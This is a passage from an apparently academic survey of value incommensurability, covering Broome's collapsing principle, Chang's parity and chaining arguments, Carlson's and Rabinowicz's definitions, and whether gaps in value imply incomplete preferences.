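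Broome finds such rows puzzling. A legal career that scores 13 has a clear advantage over music, since it has some claim to be the better career and music has none. One would expect that advantage to be enough to make it better. Broome turned this thought into the collapsing principle:

*If it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better than A.*

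If the principle is true, a hard zone cannot have vague borders. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a hard zone, and let H be a legal career in it. Music is definitely not better than H.
2. Suppose the upper border of the zone is vague. Then there is a better-paid legal career, L, for which it is borderline whether L is better than music.
3. L is definitely better than H, and music is definitely not better than H, so music is definitely not better than L.
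4. It is not definitely false that L is better than music. By the collapsing principle, L is therefore definitely better than music.
5. But L was a borderline case, so the two suppositions contradict each other.

The same reasoning applies to the lower border. A hard zone would therefore need sharp borders, so that at some salary one more dollar would change a legal career from definitely not better than music to definitely better. Few people who believe in hard zones would accept that. If the borders are vague, there is no hard zone, and whenever it is borderline whether law is better than music, it is also borderline whether music is better than law.

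Chang objects that Broome's argument needs a series in which each career is slightly better than the last, and that some careers may not allow one. A large enough salary can bring in a new consideration, such as belonging to a wealthy elite, and more of a good thing can make the whole worse. This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because a modest range of salaries for a legal career seems to form the kind of series Broome needs.

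### A counterexample and a repair

The collapsing principle is false as Broome first stated it. Broome now accepts this because of a counterexample by the philosopher Luke Elson. For his holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

Ireland is definitely not a better destination for Elson than France, because Ireland isn't large on any sharpening. But France is large on some sharpenings, so it is not definitely false that France is better. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland. The two are exactly as good as each other on any sharpening where France isn't large, so France must be large on every sharpening, which means it is definitely large.

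France is definitely not better than China, and it is not definitely false that China is better than France. The principle therefore implies that China is definitely better. This can be true only if France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

Broome replies that the example is highly contrived and does not contain a hard zone. That is fair, but Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample with an ordinary comparative, "heavier than". Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is borderline whether the crown is yet part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier than the original bronze alone, and that the original bronze and the crown together are definitely heavier than the statue. The statue would then include only some of the crown, which is wrong. Broome could answer that the vagueness here is about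 where the statue ends, not about "heavier", but the principle still needs some restriction.

Erik Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, considered a weaker principle. Under the same conditions, it concludes only that B is definitely either better than A or equally good. The comparison of France with Ireland satisfies this principle, since on every sharpening France is either better or equally good. But the principle still excludes a hard zone with vague borders. Applied to the proof above, it implies that L is definitely at least as good as music. Since L is not definitely better, L and music are equally good on some sharpening. H is worse than L, so on that sharpening H is also worse than music. But music is definitely not better than H, so there is again a contradiction.

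Broome and Carlson see no independent reason to believe the weaker principle, while Andersson and Herlitz defend it. The original principle drew its intuitive support from the thought that an advantage should be enough to make an option better, but the weaker one does not imply that. Broome's proof shows that anyone who believes in hard zones has to deny the weaker principle, and they do not seem to give up much by doing so.

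### Whether vagueness is enough

Broome has another argument, which does not need the collapsing principle. Everyone accepts that "better" is vague, so explaining a case by vagueness requires no new assumption. A hard zone is an additional assumption, so it should explain something that vagueness cannot. Elson rejects the collapsing principle but agrees with Broome's conclusion. In 2017 he argued that vagueness should be the default explanation where there are many reasonable ways to trade several considerations off against one another. Chang replies that arguing over such trade-offs is a normal part of ethics. People who weigh liberty and equality differently hold rival views of justice, and are not merely making the word "just" precise in different ways.

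Vagueness also explains why a raise seems to count for something even when it doesn't settle the choice. Law is better than music on every weighting above 0.5, and law+ is better than music on every weighting above about 0.47, so the raise gives law a somewhat stronger claim to be the better career. In a hard zone, the raise makes no such difference, because law and law+ are both definitely not better than music. Broome admits that something other than vagueness might explain how a raise can count by degrees, so he treats this argument as inconclusive.

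Broome's main evidence concerns sequences of choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. In Broome's version, the student is offered a fairly safe journey to Britain and decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous journey is available, and he takes it. He ends up with something definitely worse than he could have had. If the options are hard incommensurate, each choice was permissible, and Broome cannot find anything the student did wrong.

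If the options are vaguely ranked, he must have made a mistake somewhere, as the career example shows. Suppose the woman turns down law+ for music, and later gives up music for the original legal career. In the table of weightings above, the first choice is a mistake at 0.5 and 0.7, the second at 0.3, and both at 0.48. At least one choice is wrong on every weighting, so it is definitely true that she chose wrongly, although there may be no answer as to when.

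Broome counts this in favour of vagueness, and Chang counts it against. She calls such losses "normative leakage" and thinks people are sometimes entitled to them. A person may take up one career, change her mind and move to another at some loss, without ever having chosen irrationally. Broome and Chang disagree less than it first appears, because Broome also thinks the student may reasonably reconsider on the second day. They differ over whether the pair of choices must then have involved an error. Intuitions about that seem too uncertain to decide between the two theories.

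Chang's most direct argument against vagueness is that people can settle a borderline case arbitrarily but can't settle a hard comparison that way. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack and Jill have to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin toss wouldn't settle the question. Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". It can exist even when the stakes are low. A teacher who decides by fiat that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's hasn't settled which is more beautiful.

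Dorr and colleagues have a good reply, which uses a series of careers that alternates between law and music and improves so gradually that no career seems better or worse than its neighbour. Someone who judges this way will also be inclined to deny that any career in the series is good while its neighbour is not. But some careers at the top are good and some at the bottom are not, so somewhere a good career must be next to one that is not good. Most people would attribute this conflict to the vagueness of "good". Yet a coin toss seems no better at settling which careers are good than at settling which of two is better. If so, Chang's test separates words like "bald" from evaluative words, and both kinds can be vague. Chang might disagree, since she thinks that where to draw the line between good lives and others can be arbitrary.

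She also says that the two kinds of case feel different. People are as willing to call Herbert bald as not bald, whereas the committee is inclined to say that Aye is not more talented than Bea, and not at all inclined to say that she is. But people also say of someone like Herbert that he isn't bald and isn't *not* bald either. Dorr and colleagues point out that people who say this seem to mean he is not definitely one or the other. The committee may likewise mean that Aye is not definitely more talented than Bea.

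### The argument from comparatives

Dorr and colleagues go beyond defending vagueness and argue that any two careers must be comparable because of the logic of "more", "as" and "-er". Their principle, Comparability, covers all comparative expressions. If two things can be assessed for some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. The condition excludes nonsensical questions, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two.

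Part of their evidence is that certain inferences sound valid. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, it seems to follow that Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. But if the two papers were incommensurable, Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's, yet Kyle's would not be better.

An opponent could suggest that people who use these sentences just assume that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences such as "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus". A speaker who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" is clearly assuming that Ryan has a Ferrari, but there is no similar sign that someone who says the sentence about Taylor and Kyle is assuming anything about how their papers compare.

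Their other main argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose a clarinettist's career and the same career with ten dollars more are both incommensurable with some legal career. The same should be true of other pairs of clarinet careers that differ by ten dollars, though the legal career may vary from pair to pair. Placing each legal career between its two clarinet careers gives a chain in which each career is incommensurable with the next. If the chain ran from a career that isn't good to one that is, a good career would be next to one that isn't good somewhere in the chain. By Strong Monotonicity, the good one would be better, but the two are supposed to be incommensurable. So either every career in the chain is good or none is. Since the chain can be extended to almost any career, either almost all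 careers would be good or almost none would, which is absurd.

One could object that the chain breaks at the line between good careers and the rest. Dorr and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so the chain would have to break at each of these lines too. That would soon leave little room for incommensurability.

Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. The unanimity model suggests one way to resist them. Suppose that a career is good if and only if it totals at least 5 on every reasonable weighting. Law totals 6.8 and 5.2, so it is good. A career as a poet that scores 3 for income and 9 for fulfilment totals 4.8 on the first weighting and 7.2 on the second, so it is not good. But law is not better than poetry, because poetry has the higher total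 on the second weighting. Strong Monotonicity therefore fails here, but it is still true that anything at least as good as a good career is good. Dorr and colleagues also accept this weaker rule, which does not exclude incommensurability.

The reply implies that law is a good career, that poetry is not, and that law is still not better, which sounds very odd. Dorr and colleagues think it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good, and they doubt that anyone can explain away this impression. Their opponents think it equally obvious that a ten-dollar raise need not make either law or music the better career. Dorr and colleagues can explain that impression as a confusion between "not better" and "not definitely better", which gives them some advantage in the dispute about value.

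### From comparatives to complete preferences

The word "prefer" is not a comparative, so the argument does not apply directly to preferences. Dorr and colleagues extend it to them by claiming that a person prefers one thing to another exactly when she likes it more. Since "likes more" is a comparative, Comparability then implies that all agents have complete preferences, whether or not they are rational. As evidence, they note that it sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. Finnish speakers would naturally express "I prefer tea to coffee" as "I like tea more than coffee", and Irish, Hindi and Mandarin also use comparatives to express preferences.

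If they are right, premise 2 is false. The objection to definition D, which requires complete preferences, would then fail, but there would also be much less reason to include the requirement, since it would exclude nothing that has preferences. Because "more" is transitive, the argument also implies that nobody, however confused, can have intransitive preferences, which most people will not accept. Dorr and colleagues recognise this, and advise readers who can't believe their conclusion to reject the link between preferring and liking more rather than Comparability.

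That is the best place to resist the argument. A preference, in the sense that premise 2 needs, is an attitude to a pair of options. A woman can like law for its income and music for its fulfilment without having formed such an attitude, and the logic of "more" does not imply that she has. If a preference were just a difference in strength between two separate likings, a gap in her preferences would require likings whose strengths cannot be compared.

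### Whether an agent with no determinate ranking satisfies completeness

Suppose, then, that vagueness is the right explanation. On every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7, law is better than music, music is better than law, or they are equally good. So it is definitely true that one of the three holds, though no particular one definitely does. Vagueness understood this way leaves the ranking of careers complete. The three judgements in the small-improvement test also cannot all be true, since on every weighting at least one of them is false.

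The same result holds for preferences if the vagueness is in the word "prefers". Write $L \succsim_w M$ for "law scores at least as high as music on weighting $w$". The supervaluationist and the unanimity model use the same weightings but require different things:

$$\text{Supervaluation: for every } w,\ (L \succsim_w M \text{ or } M \succsim_w L).$$

$$\text{Unanimity: (for every } w,\ L \succsim_w M) \text{ or (for every } w,\ M \succsim_w L).$$

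The first statement is true of the woman and the second is false. If the weightings are different ways of making "she prefers" precise, her preferences are definitely complete, but it is indeterminate what they are. If they are considerations that must all agree before she prefers anything, her preferences have a gap. The arithmetic is the same either way, so we cannot use it to tell which description is correct.

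"Better career" might be vague even though the woman's attitude is clear, because she has thought about both careers and has no preference between them. Her preferences would then have a genuine gap, and premise 2 would be true of her even if Broome is right about value. Premise 2 is in doubt only if it is vague whether she prefers law, prefers music or is indifferent, and if supervaluationism is the right account of that vagueness. Some philosophers deny that every statement containing vague words is either true or not true, and they have no reason to accept that her preferences must be complete.

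Even in that case, definition D would give its defenders less than they might want, because the woman would satisfy completeness but no single utility function would definitely be hers. An observer could predict only the preferences she has on every weighting, such as her preference for law+ over law, and these are exactly the preferences the unanimity model gives her.

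## Telling parity from incomparability

Suppose that neither ignorance nor vagueness explains the woman's judgement about the two careers. Then neither law nor music is better, and they are not equally good. Raz concluded that such careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this conclusion is premature because it depends on the trichotomy thesis, which says that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. The small-improvement test does not support that thesis, because it rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good" but leaves open whether there is a fourth relation.

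Chang argues for another relation by elimination:

1. In some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. These pairs are not borderline cases of the three relations.
3. At least some of them are still comparable.
4. So a fourth relation sometimes holds between comparable options. Chang calls it parity, or being "on a par".

Chang supports premise 1 with the small-improvement test and premise 2 with the arguments against vagueness. Premise 3 is what separates her from Raz.

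### Why a definition does not settle the matter

An opponent could say that "incomparable" means "neither better, worse nor equally good", which would make parity impossible by definition. Chang answers in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* with a story about two people who meet while fishing. The first comes from a community that thinks that of any two comparable things, one must be better. The second, from across the river, says that their two fish are equally good. The first replies that the fish must then be incomparable. The second points out that a fish and its exact duplicate can surely be compared, although neither is better.

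It is more natural to think that the first has overlooked a relation than that the two just use the word "comparable" differently. If so, the ordinary idea of comparability does not come with a fixed list of relations, and the trichotomy thesis needs a defence. The story does not show that the thesis is false. Duplicates are an undisputed example of equality, but Chang has no equally simple example of parity, so she needs a longer argument.

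### The chaining argument

Chang compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, on the assumption that neither was more creative and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect of creativity, then another slightly worse than that, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. The argument runs back up the series:

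1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
2. Small steps, each a change in a single respect, lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

Since none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

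Premise 3 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. Under this principle, a small change in one respect cannot make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. If there is some difference in value between a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law, she asks, how could a tiny change to one of them leave no difference, not even a difference of zero?

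The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the series would be unnecessary, because Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. The assumption is controversial, and anyone who believes in incomparability has a reason to reject it, since two incomparable things can both be better than a third.

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one state is better than another only if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. If two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another, the states are incomparable. Raising the first person's level in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better than the first, so one small change makes the states comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where the relevant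 considerations can be traded off against each other.

A long series of raises can also introduce a new consideration, such as belonging to a wealthy elite. Chang made this objection to Broome's series. The better-paid career may then be comparable with hang gliding for a reason that does not apply at lower salaries. Chang proposes improving one career while worsening the other, so that neither has to change as much. The argument needs only one pair for which a suitable series exists, and Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are such a pair.

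### Elson's dilemma

The argument has the same form as a sorites. Someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Chang replies that sound arguments can have this form too. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number in the series is a natural number. The argument about wealth fails because "rich" is vague. Chang suggests that "comparable" is not vague, because things are either comparable or not and cannot be more or less so, but she is not sure that this settles the matter. It probably does not, since people rarely use "adult" in degrees either, and that word has no sharp boundary in ordinary use.

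Her main defence is that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson accepts this for the sake of argument and replies that the vagueness could be elsewhere in the series. Perhaps Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, and some sculptors in between are borderline cases of being comparable with him. Similarly, a millionaire is definitely rich, although it is vague where wealth begins. Premise 3 would still seem just as compelling, because a small enough step never seems to matter when a word is vague.

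If "comparable" is vague, the argument is probably a sorites. If it is precise, an opponent must say that one small improvement ends the comparability at some exact point in the series. Premise 3 denies that any such point exists, so anyone who accepts it has already rejected the opponent's view, and the rest of the argument adds nothing. The argument's defenders would therefore have to defend premise 3 itself.

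Elson admits that this does not prove the argument fallacious. We know that the argument about wealth fails because millionaires are obviously rich, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Chang's later work does not seem to remove the difficulty. Her *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* lists Elson among the philosophers who explain hard comparisons by vagueness, and raises two objections to them. The first is that arbitrary stipulation does not settle such comparisons. The second is that vagueness would rule out "normative leakage", the loss that a series of rational choices can bring, which Chang thinks hard cases permit. Both objections apply to people who think the hard case is itself borderline, but not to someone who thinks it is definitely a case of incomparability and that only the boundary is vague.

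A parallel argument makes the difficulty worse. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, and it seems that no small improvement could turn a sculptor less creative than Mozart into one who is not. Repeating this step from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo implies that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, which contradicts the assumption that neither was more creative. Chang must therefore allow that Mozart stops being more creative somewhere in the series, sharply or vaguely. Her opponent can say that comparability ends in the same place. Chang could answer that replacing one relation with another is a smaller change than losing every relation, so a small improvement could more easily do the first than the second. This answer has some force, but it is hard to see how she could prove it to someone who does not share the intuition.

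### Boot and Andersson on small changes

Elson explains why the difference principle might be false but leaves it looking plausible. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues instead that small changes in one respect regularly cause other changes that affect comparability. In his example, career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and the poor career C scores 1 and 5.

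C is worse than B in both respects, so comparing them requires no trade-off. If C's salary rises in small steps, no trade-off is needed until it passes 5. C is then better than B in salary but worse in the other respect, so comparing them does require one. Since the dispute is about whether such trade-offs are possible, the easy comparison of B with C is no evidence that B is comparable with A.

Chang's restriction of the principle is a reply to this. The restricted principle covers only cases where trade-offs are possible, so the series has to start from a career that already requires one. Boot's next example is a career scoring 6 and 5. He says that if the extra salary is trivial, we can ignore it and still avoid a trade-off. If it is not, anyone who calls B better is already assuming that salary can be weighed against environment.

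This part of the objection works only against an argument aimed at people who reject all such weighing, and Raz did not reject all of it. As Boot reports, Raz allowed that a large amount of one good may be better than a given amount of another, even when a smaller amount would be incommensurable with it. The earlier career example shows how that can happen. If salary deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, B is better than C on every weighting until C's salary reaches about 7.1, although the comparison requires a trade-off once that salary passes 5. The comparison becomes difficult only between about 7.1 and 16.7, where the weightings disagree.

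Boot's last objection concerns what happens at the second point. Suppose it would be irrational to choose C over B while C's salary is low. Once C has become A, either choice is reasonable, although the careers are not equally good. Several philosophers, including Raz, take this as a sign of incomparability, so Chang cannot assume that the careers remain comparable without assuming that these philosophers are wrong. Boot concedes that Chang could make a similar complaint about them, but thinks the burden of proof is on the person proposing a new relation.

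Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also suspects that the difference principle begs the question, and adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost any excellent thing is comparable with a bad enough example of another kind, and small steps usually connect that bad example to an excellent one. Chang's restriction leaves some room, since the principle does not apply where considerations cannot be balanced. But whether income and fulfilment can be balanced in the hard cases is close to what she and Raz disagree about. The chaining argument therefore shows that parity fits well with a natural thought about small changes, but gives someone already convinced of incomparability little reason to change their mind.

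### A difference that favours neither option

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that a fourth relation exists, not what it is like. Chang describes the relation by asking whether the difference in value between two things favours one of them and whether that difference has any size.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | More than zero |
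| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | More than zero |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to describe | None, not even zero |

Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, so the difference between them has some size. But both were geniuses, and the difference favours neither. Chang says they are in the same neighbourhood of creativity, and that the careers of Raz's lawyer and clarinettist may be in the same neighbourhood of value. She thinks it would be odd to know that much about two careers and still call them incomparable.

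Chang once compared a difference without direction to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, but this doesn't rank either city above the other. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the comparison seriously flawed, because one career can be better than another, but one city can be "more distant" than another only from some third place. To compare the cities themselves, we have to use a property such as how far north each is, which gives the difference a direction. If Chang replied that the difference is one of kind and not of amount, Carlson thinks she would be describing something very like incomparability.

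Carlson tries to do better by defining parity from "better than" alone. One item is "almost better" than another if it is not better, but either everything better than the first is better than the second, or everything worse than the second is worse than the first. Two items are then on a par if neither is better than the other and some third item meets one of these conditions:

- It is better than one of the two and almost better than the other.
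- It is worse than one of the two, and the other is almost better than it.

Carlson intends this to cover all possible items of the relevant kind, but the musical career and a series of legal careers whose income scores rise by 0.1 at a time are enough to show how it works. The weightings are the same as before. A legal career scoring 13.3 for income is better than the original one, which scored 8. It is not better than music, because on the weighting that favours fulfilment it totals 6.79 to music's 6.8. But every legal career in the series that is better than it, from 13.4 upwards, is better than music. So the 13.3 career is almost better than music, and the original legal career and music are on a par.

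Parity defined this way has the features Chang wants. Nothing is on a par with itself, and if law is on a par with music, then music is on a par with law. Parity is also not transitive, because law and law+ can both be on a par with music even though law+ is better than law.

The definition does not settle whether law and music are comparable, though. Raz could accept every ranking of careers in the example and still call law and music incomparable. Carlson uses a strengthened chaining argument to show that items satisfying the definition are comparable. The legal career scoring 13.4 is better than music and therefore comparable with it. Lowering the score to 13.3 leaves the two comparable, as does each further small step down to 8. Carlson recognises that without this argument the definition may also cover incomparable items, and does not claim that parity exists.

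A successful definition would not make parity less real than the other relations. Joshua Gert tried to explain parity in terms of which choices are mistakes, and Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replied that Gert had explained "better" and "equally good" in the same terms. Describing parity as "comparable, but not better, worse or equally good" would not make it less real either. Red can be described as the colour that is not blue, green, orange and so on, but it is still a colour like the others.

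### Rough equality

Before Chang, Derek Parfit had suggested that some comparisons are rough. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared Proust with Keats. He thought that if neither was the greater writer, they need not have been exactly equal, because such precision is impossible even in principle. Yet some poets are greater writers than some novelists. Parfit later called such comparisons "imprecise". One painful ordeal may be precisely twice as bad as another if the pain is equally intense and lasts twice as long. But when ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no scale for measuring exactly how much worse one is.

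In conversation with Chang, Parfit sometimes listed six relations: better, worse and equally good, each in a precise and an imprecise form. Chang takes this to mean that he wanted to keep the trichotomy and only make it less exact. She argues that he could not, because imprecise equality is a fourth relation. If one thing is imprecisely better than another, it is still better. But two things that are imprecisely equally good need not be equally good, because a third thing could be better than only one of them. True equality does not allow that, as the small-improvement test shows. Chang thinks "parity" is a less misleading name for imprecise equality.

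She also thinks that very different things can sometimes be exactly equally good. Someone might enjoy coffee with whiskey just as much as coffee with chocolate, if enjoyment is so coarse that any noticeable improvement to either drink would make it the more enjoyable one. So we can't assume that two things are only roughly equal because they are very different.

The view of James Griffin, another early defender of rough equality, is harder to classify. Chang first thought his idea was the same as hers, but later suspected that he had some kind of indeterminacy in mind. The ordinary sense of "roughly equal" is different from both. As Carlson notes, someone who accepts the trichotomy will say that if two things are roughly equal, either they are exactly equal or one is slightly better. On that reading, a modest raise should normally settle the choice, but in the hard cases it does not.

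Another way to avoid a fourth relation is to loosen equality. Andersson and Herlitz describe a proposal by Nien-hê Hsieh in which values sort things into clumps, and everything in a clump counts as equally good. Chang objects that law, law+ and music could then all be in the same clump even though law+ is better than law. Law+ would be better than law, which is exactly as good as music, but not better than music.

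### Whether parity counts as incompleteness

If two careers are on a par and someone's attitude matches the careers' value, she prefers neither career and is not indifferent between them, so she has none of the three attitudes that completeness allows. The same is true if the careers are incomparable. Premise 2 requires only that people lack all three attitudes to some pair of options, so it does not depend on whether Chang or Raz is right.

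Chang also concludes that the usual repair of decision theory does not go far enough. Theorists who give up completeness often use a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Chang says that such orderings "underdescribe" the attitudes a rational agent can have. For example, two women might each have no preference between a career in law and one in music, yet not be indifferent between them. One has found no way to compare the careers, while the other has compared them and regards them as on a par. A partial ordering leaves the pair unranked for both women, and so does the unanimity model.

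"Incomplete" may be the wrong word for the second woman's preferences. It suggests that she has yet to form an attitude, or that none is available, when she has one that the theory leaves out. She might even have views that a partial ordering cannot represent. Chang suggests that differences in value can themselves be ranked, so that Mozart differs less in creativity from Michelangelo than from Talentlessi. The woman could similarly think that law and music are closer to each other in value than either is to a much worse third career.

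Her choice will not reveal which of the two women she is. Boot argues that parity and incomparability have the same consequences for choice, because in both cases a person may rationally choose either option, but the choice is not unimportant. Chang disagrees, since she thinks reason can guide a choice between options on a par but not between incomparable ones. In 2005 she suggested that a person facing options on a par may choose either, provided that she respects her earlier choices and does not end up with something worse than she could have had. Boot replies that someone choosing between incomparable options has to take the same care. If that is right, an experimenter who records only choices cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, but one who also asks people how they compare the options might be able to.

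Definition D allows only three attitudes, so it still excludes both women, whatever we call the second one's attitude. A defender of D could add parity as a fourth, so that an agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, she prefers one, is indifferent, or regards them as on a par. The second woman would then qualify, but the first would not. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, models the distinction formally by asking which preferences a person ought to have or may have.

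But the amended requirement is much weaker than the original. A utility function gives each option a single number, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so the function cannot represent parity. The defender would also have to explain how regarding two options as on a par differs from merely having no preference between them. Otherwise, we could relabel every preference gap as parity, and no gap would count against completeness.

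## Moving from a gap in value to a gap in preference

Raz and Chang disagree about whether law and music are comparable, but both argue mainly about how good the careers are and what reasons there are for choosing them. Completeness is a condition on preferences, and a person can firmly prefer one career even though neither is better. Inferring a gap in preference from a gap in value therefore requires a further premise connecting the two.

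In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot moves quickly from a gap in value to a gap in preference. He argues that "better", "worse" and "roughly equally good" do not cover every way two options can be related, and concludes that preference and indifference do not cover every attitude to them. But he says that these value relations hold "impartially", meaning independently of anyone's personal intuitions or subjective preferences, so we cannot infer from them what anyone prefers.

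One of Boot's examples shows the problem. A health service can afford to treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the 1,000 have a serious form of a disease and would each gain one year of healthy life from treatment, while the other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Boot cites a study in which people weighed severity against benefit, and their weights differed by a factor of 70. He takes this as a sign that there is no impartially correct weight. But the people in the study did assign weights, and the variation is what we would expect if each of them had complete preferences and they disagreed.

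Boot also describes Derek Parfit's view that a person could reasonably save either her own life or the lives of strangers, whether there were two strangers or two thousand. But someone might firmly prefer to save herself if there were fewer than fifty strangers and to save them if there were more. So the range in which either choice is reasonable doesn't show how wide the gap is in any particular person's preferences.

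Boot adds that individuals may be unable to say how much of one value would make up for a loss of another, so their choices need not reveal a preference. He quotes Raz's remark that revealed preferences are "a very incomplete and misleading clue to people's valuations". Premise 2 requires a claim like Boot's, but that claim is about people, and the incommensurability of the values does not establish it.

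### Required and permitted preferences

Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz made the distance between value and preference explicit. They explained value relations through the responses that it is rational to have, an approach known as a fitting-attitude analysis. Gert wrote mostly about which choices would be mistakes, and Rabinowicz about preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Rabinowicz's version:

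- A is better than B if and only if rationality requires preferring A to B.
- A and B are on a par if and only if rationality permits preferring A to B and also permits preferring B to A.

Rabinowicz considers four attitudes a person might have toward a pair of options: preferring A, preferring B, being indifferent, and having no preference. Each attitude may be rationally permissible or impermissible. If at least one is always permissible, there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible combinations.

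| Attitudes that rationality permits | Combinations | Relation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Only preferring A | 1 | A is better |
| Only preferring B | 1 | B is better |
| Only indifference | 1 | Equally good |
| Only a preference gap | 1 | Incomparable |
| Preferring A and preferring B, with or without the other two | 4 | On a par |
| Any other mixture | 7 | No familiar name |

Rabinowicz presents these fifteen as logical possibilities, and some may never occur. Only one requires a gap in preference. Two of the four kinds of parity permit such a gap, but none requires it.

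In the career example, two people can face options on a par without either having a gap in their preferences. Suppose rationality permits any weight for income from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to fulfilment. Maya gives income a weight of 0.6, and Tom gives it 0.4.

| Option | Maya's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Music | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law+ | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Maya prefers law to music, and Tom has the opposite preference. Both preferences are permissible, so the careers are on a par. Law+ and music are also on a par, since Maya and Tom disagree about them too. But law+ is better than law, because every permitted weighting ranks it higher. The values of the three careers therefore fit the small-improvement test. Yet Maya and Tom each give every career a single number, so each can rank any two careers. Their preferences are complete, and neither is making a mistake.

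The arithmetic is the same as in the unanimity model, but there the weightings all belong to one woman, who prefers a career only if it ranks higher on every one of them. Here, each weighting could belong to a different person, and a career is better only if all these people would prefer it. Anyone who infers a preference gap from parity is treating the range of preferences that different people could reasonably have as if it were one person's state of mind.

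Gert's original model used less information. It gave each option a range, which he understood as the strengths of preference for it that rationality permits, and counted one option as better only if its whole range lay above the other's. In the career example, law's total runs from 5.2 to 6.8 across the permitted weightings, and law+'s from 5.35 to 7.15. Because these ranges overlap, Gert's rule does not count law+ as better than law, although every weighting favours it. Chang proved a more general version of this objection. When two options' ranges overlap, one option's range reaches at least as high as the other's. Under Gert's rule, any improvement that makes this option better than it was also makes it better than the other option, so no small improvement to it could leave the two on a par.

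Chang also considered a rule that compares the tops of the two ranges and then the bottoms. This makes law+ better than law, but also better than music, whose range is 5.2 to 6.8. Her own counterexample uses apple, orange and pineapple juice. The three might be on a par in taste, while a blend of any two might be better than either of its ingredients but not better than the third juice. The rule can't allow this, because one of any three options on a par has a range within the limits set by the other two, so anything better than those two is also better than it. Whole rankings avoid the problem because they record which valuations go together in one person's preferences.

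Chang objects to Gert's analysis itself. His definition of parity also fits incomparable options, since choosing either of those need not be a mistake. And if "better" meant "what it would be a mistake not to choose", saying that a person may sometimes settle for what is merely good enough would be a contradiction. Chang does not favor that view, but she doubts that a definition can refute it. She thinks that how two things compare in value is a different question from how a person ought to respond to them.

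The case of Maya and Tom requires only that people can reasonably have opposite preferences when neither option is better, so it does not depend on the analysis being a correct definition. If Chang is right that value and rational response are separate matters, the step from one to the other even more clearly needs an argument.

Johan Gustafsson has replied to Rabinowicz that the argument for parity can be repeated for preferences. If it establishes a fourth value relation, it should also establish a fourth preference relation, in addition to preferring the first option, preferring the second, and being indifferent. Someone with this fourth attitude would not have complete preferences under definition D. But the repeated argument would have to start by assuming a person who prefers neither of two options and is not indifferent between them, so it could not show that such people exist.

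### Raz on what the will does

Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, asks how people act when their reasons do not favour one option. He contrasts the "rationalist" picture of human action, on which a person typically does what she thinks she has the strongest reason to do, with the "classical" picture, which he defends. On the classical picture, a person typically has several eligible options, meaning options she could choose without going against her reasons, and her will selects one of them. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, gives the example of someone ordering dinner in a town where five takeaways are better than all the rest but incommensurable with one another. Her reasons rule out the other takeaways, and her will selects one of the five.

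Elson reconstructs Raz's argument that this situation is normal. Only desires could rank nearly all the options that other considerations leave unranked, but desires do not provide reasons, so reasons usually leave several options open. The argument allows that people have desires. If the woman wants to be a musician more than a lawyer, Raz would say that this does not give her a stronger reason to choose music, but she may still prefer it.

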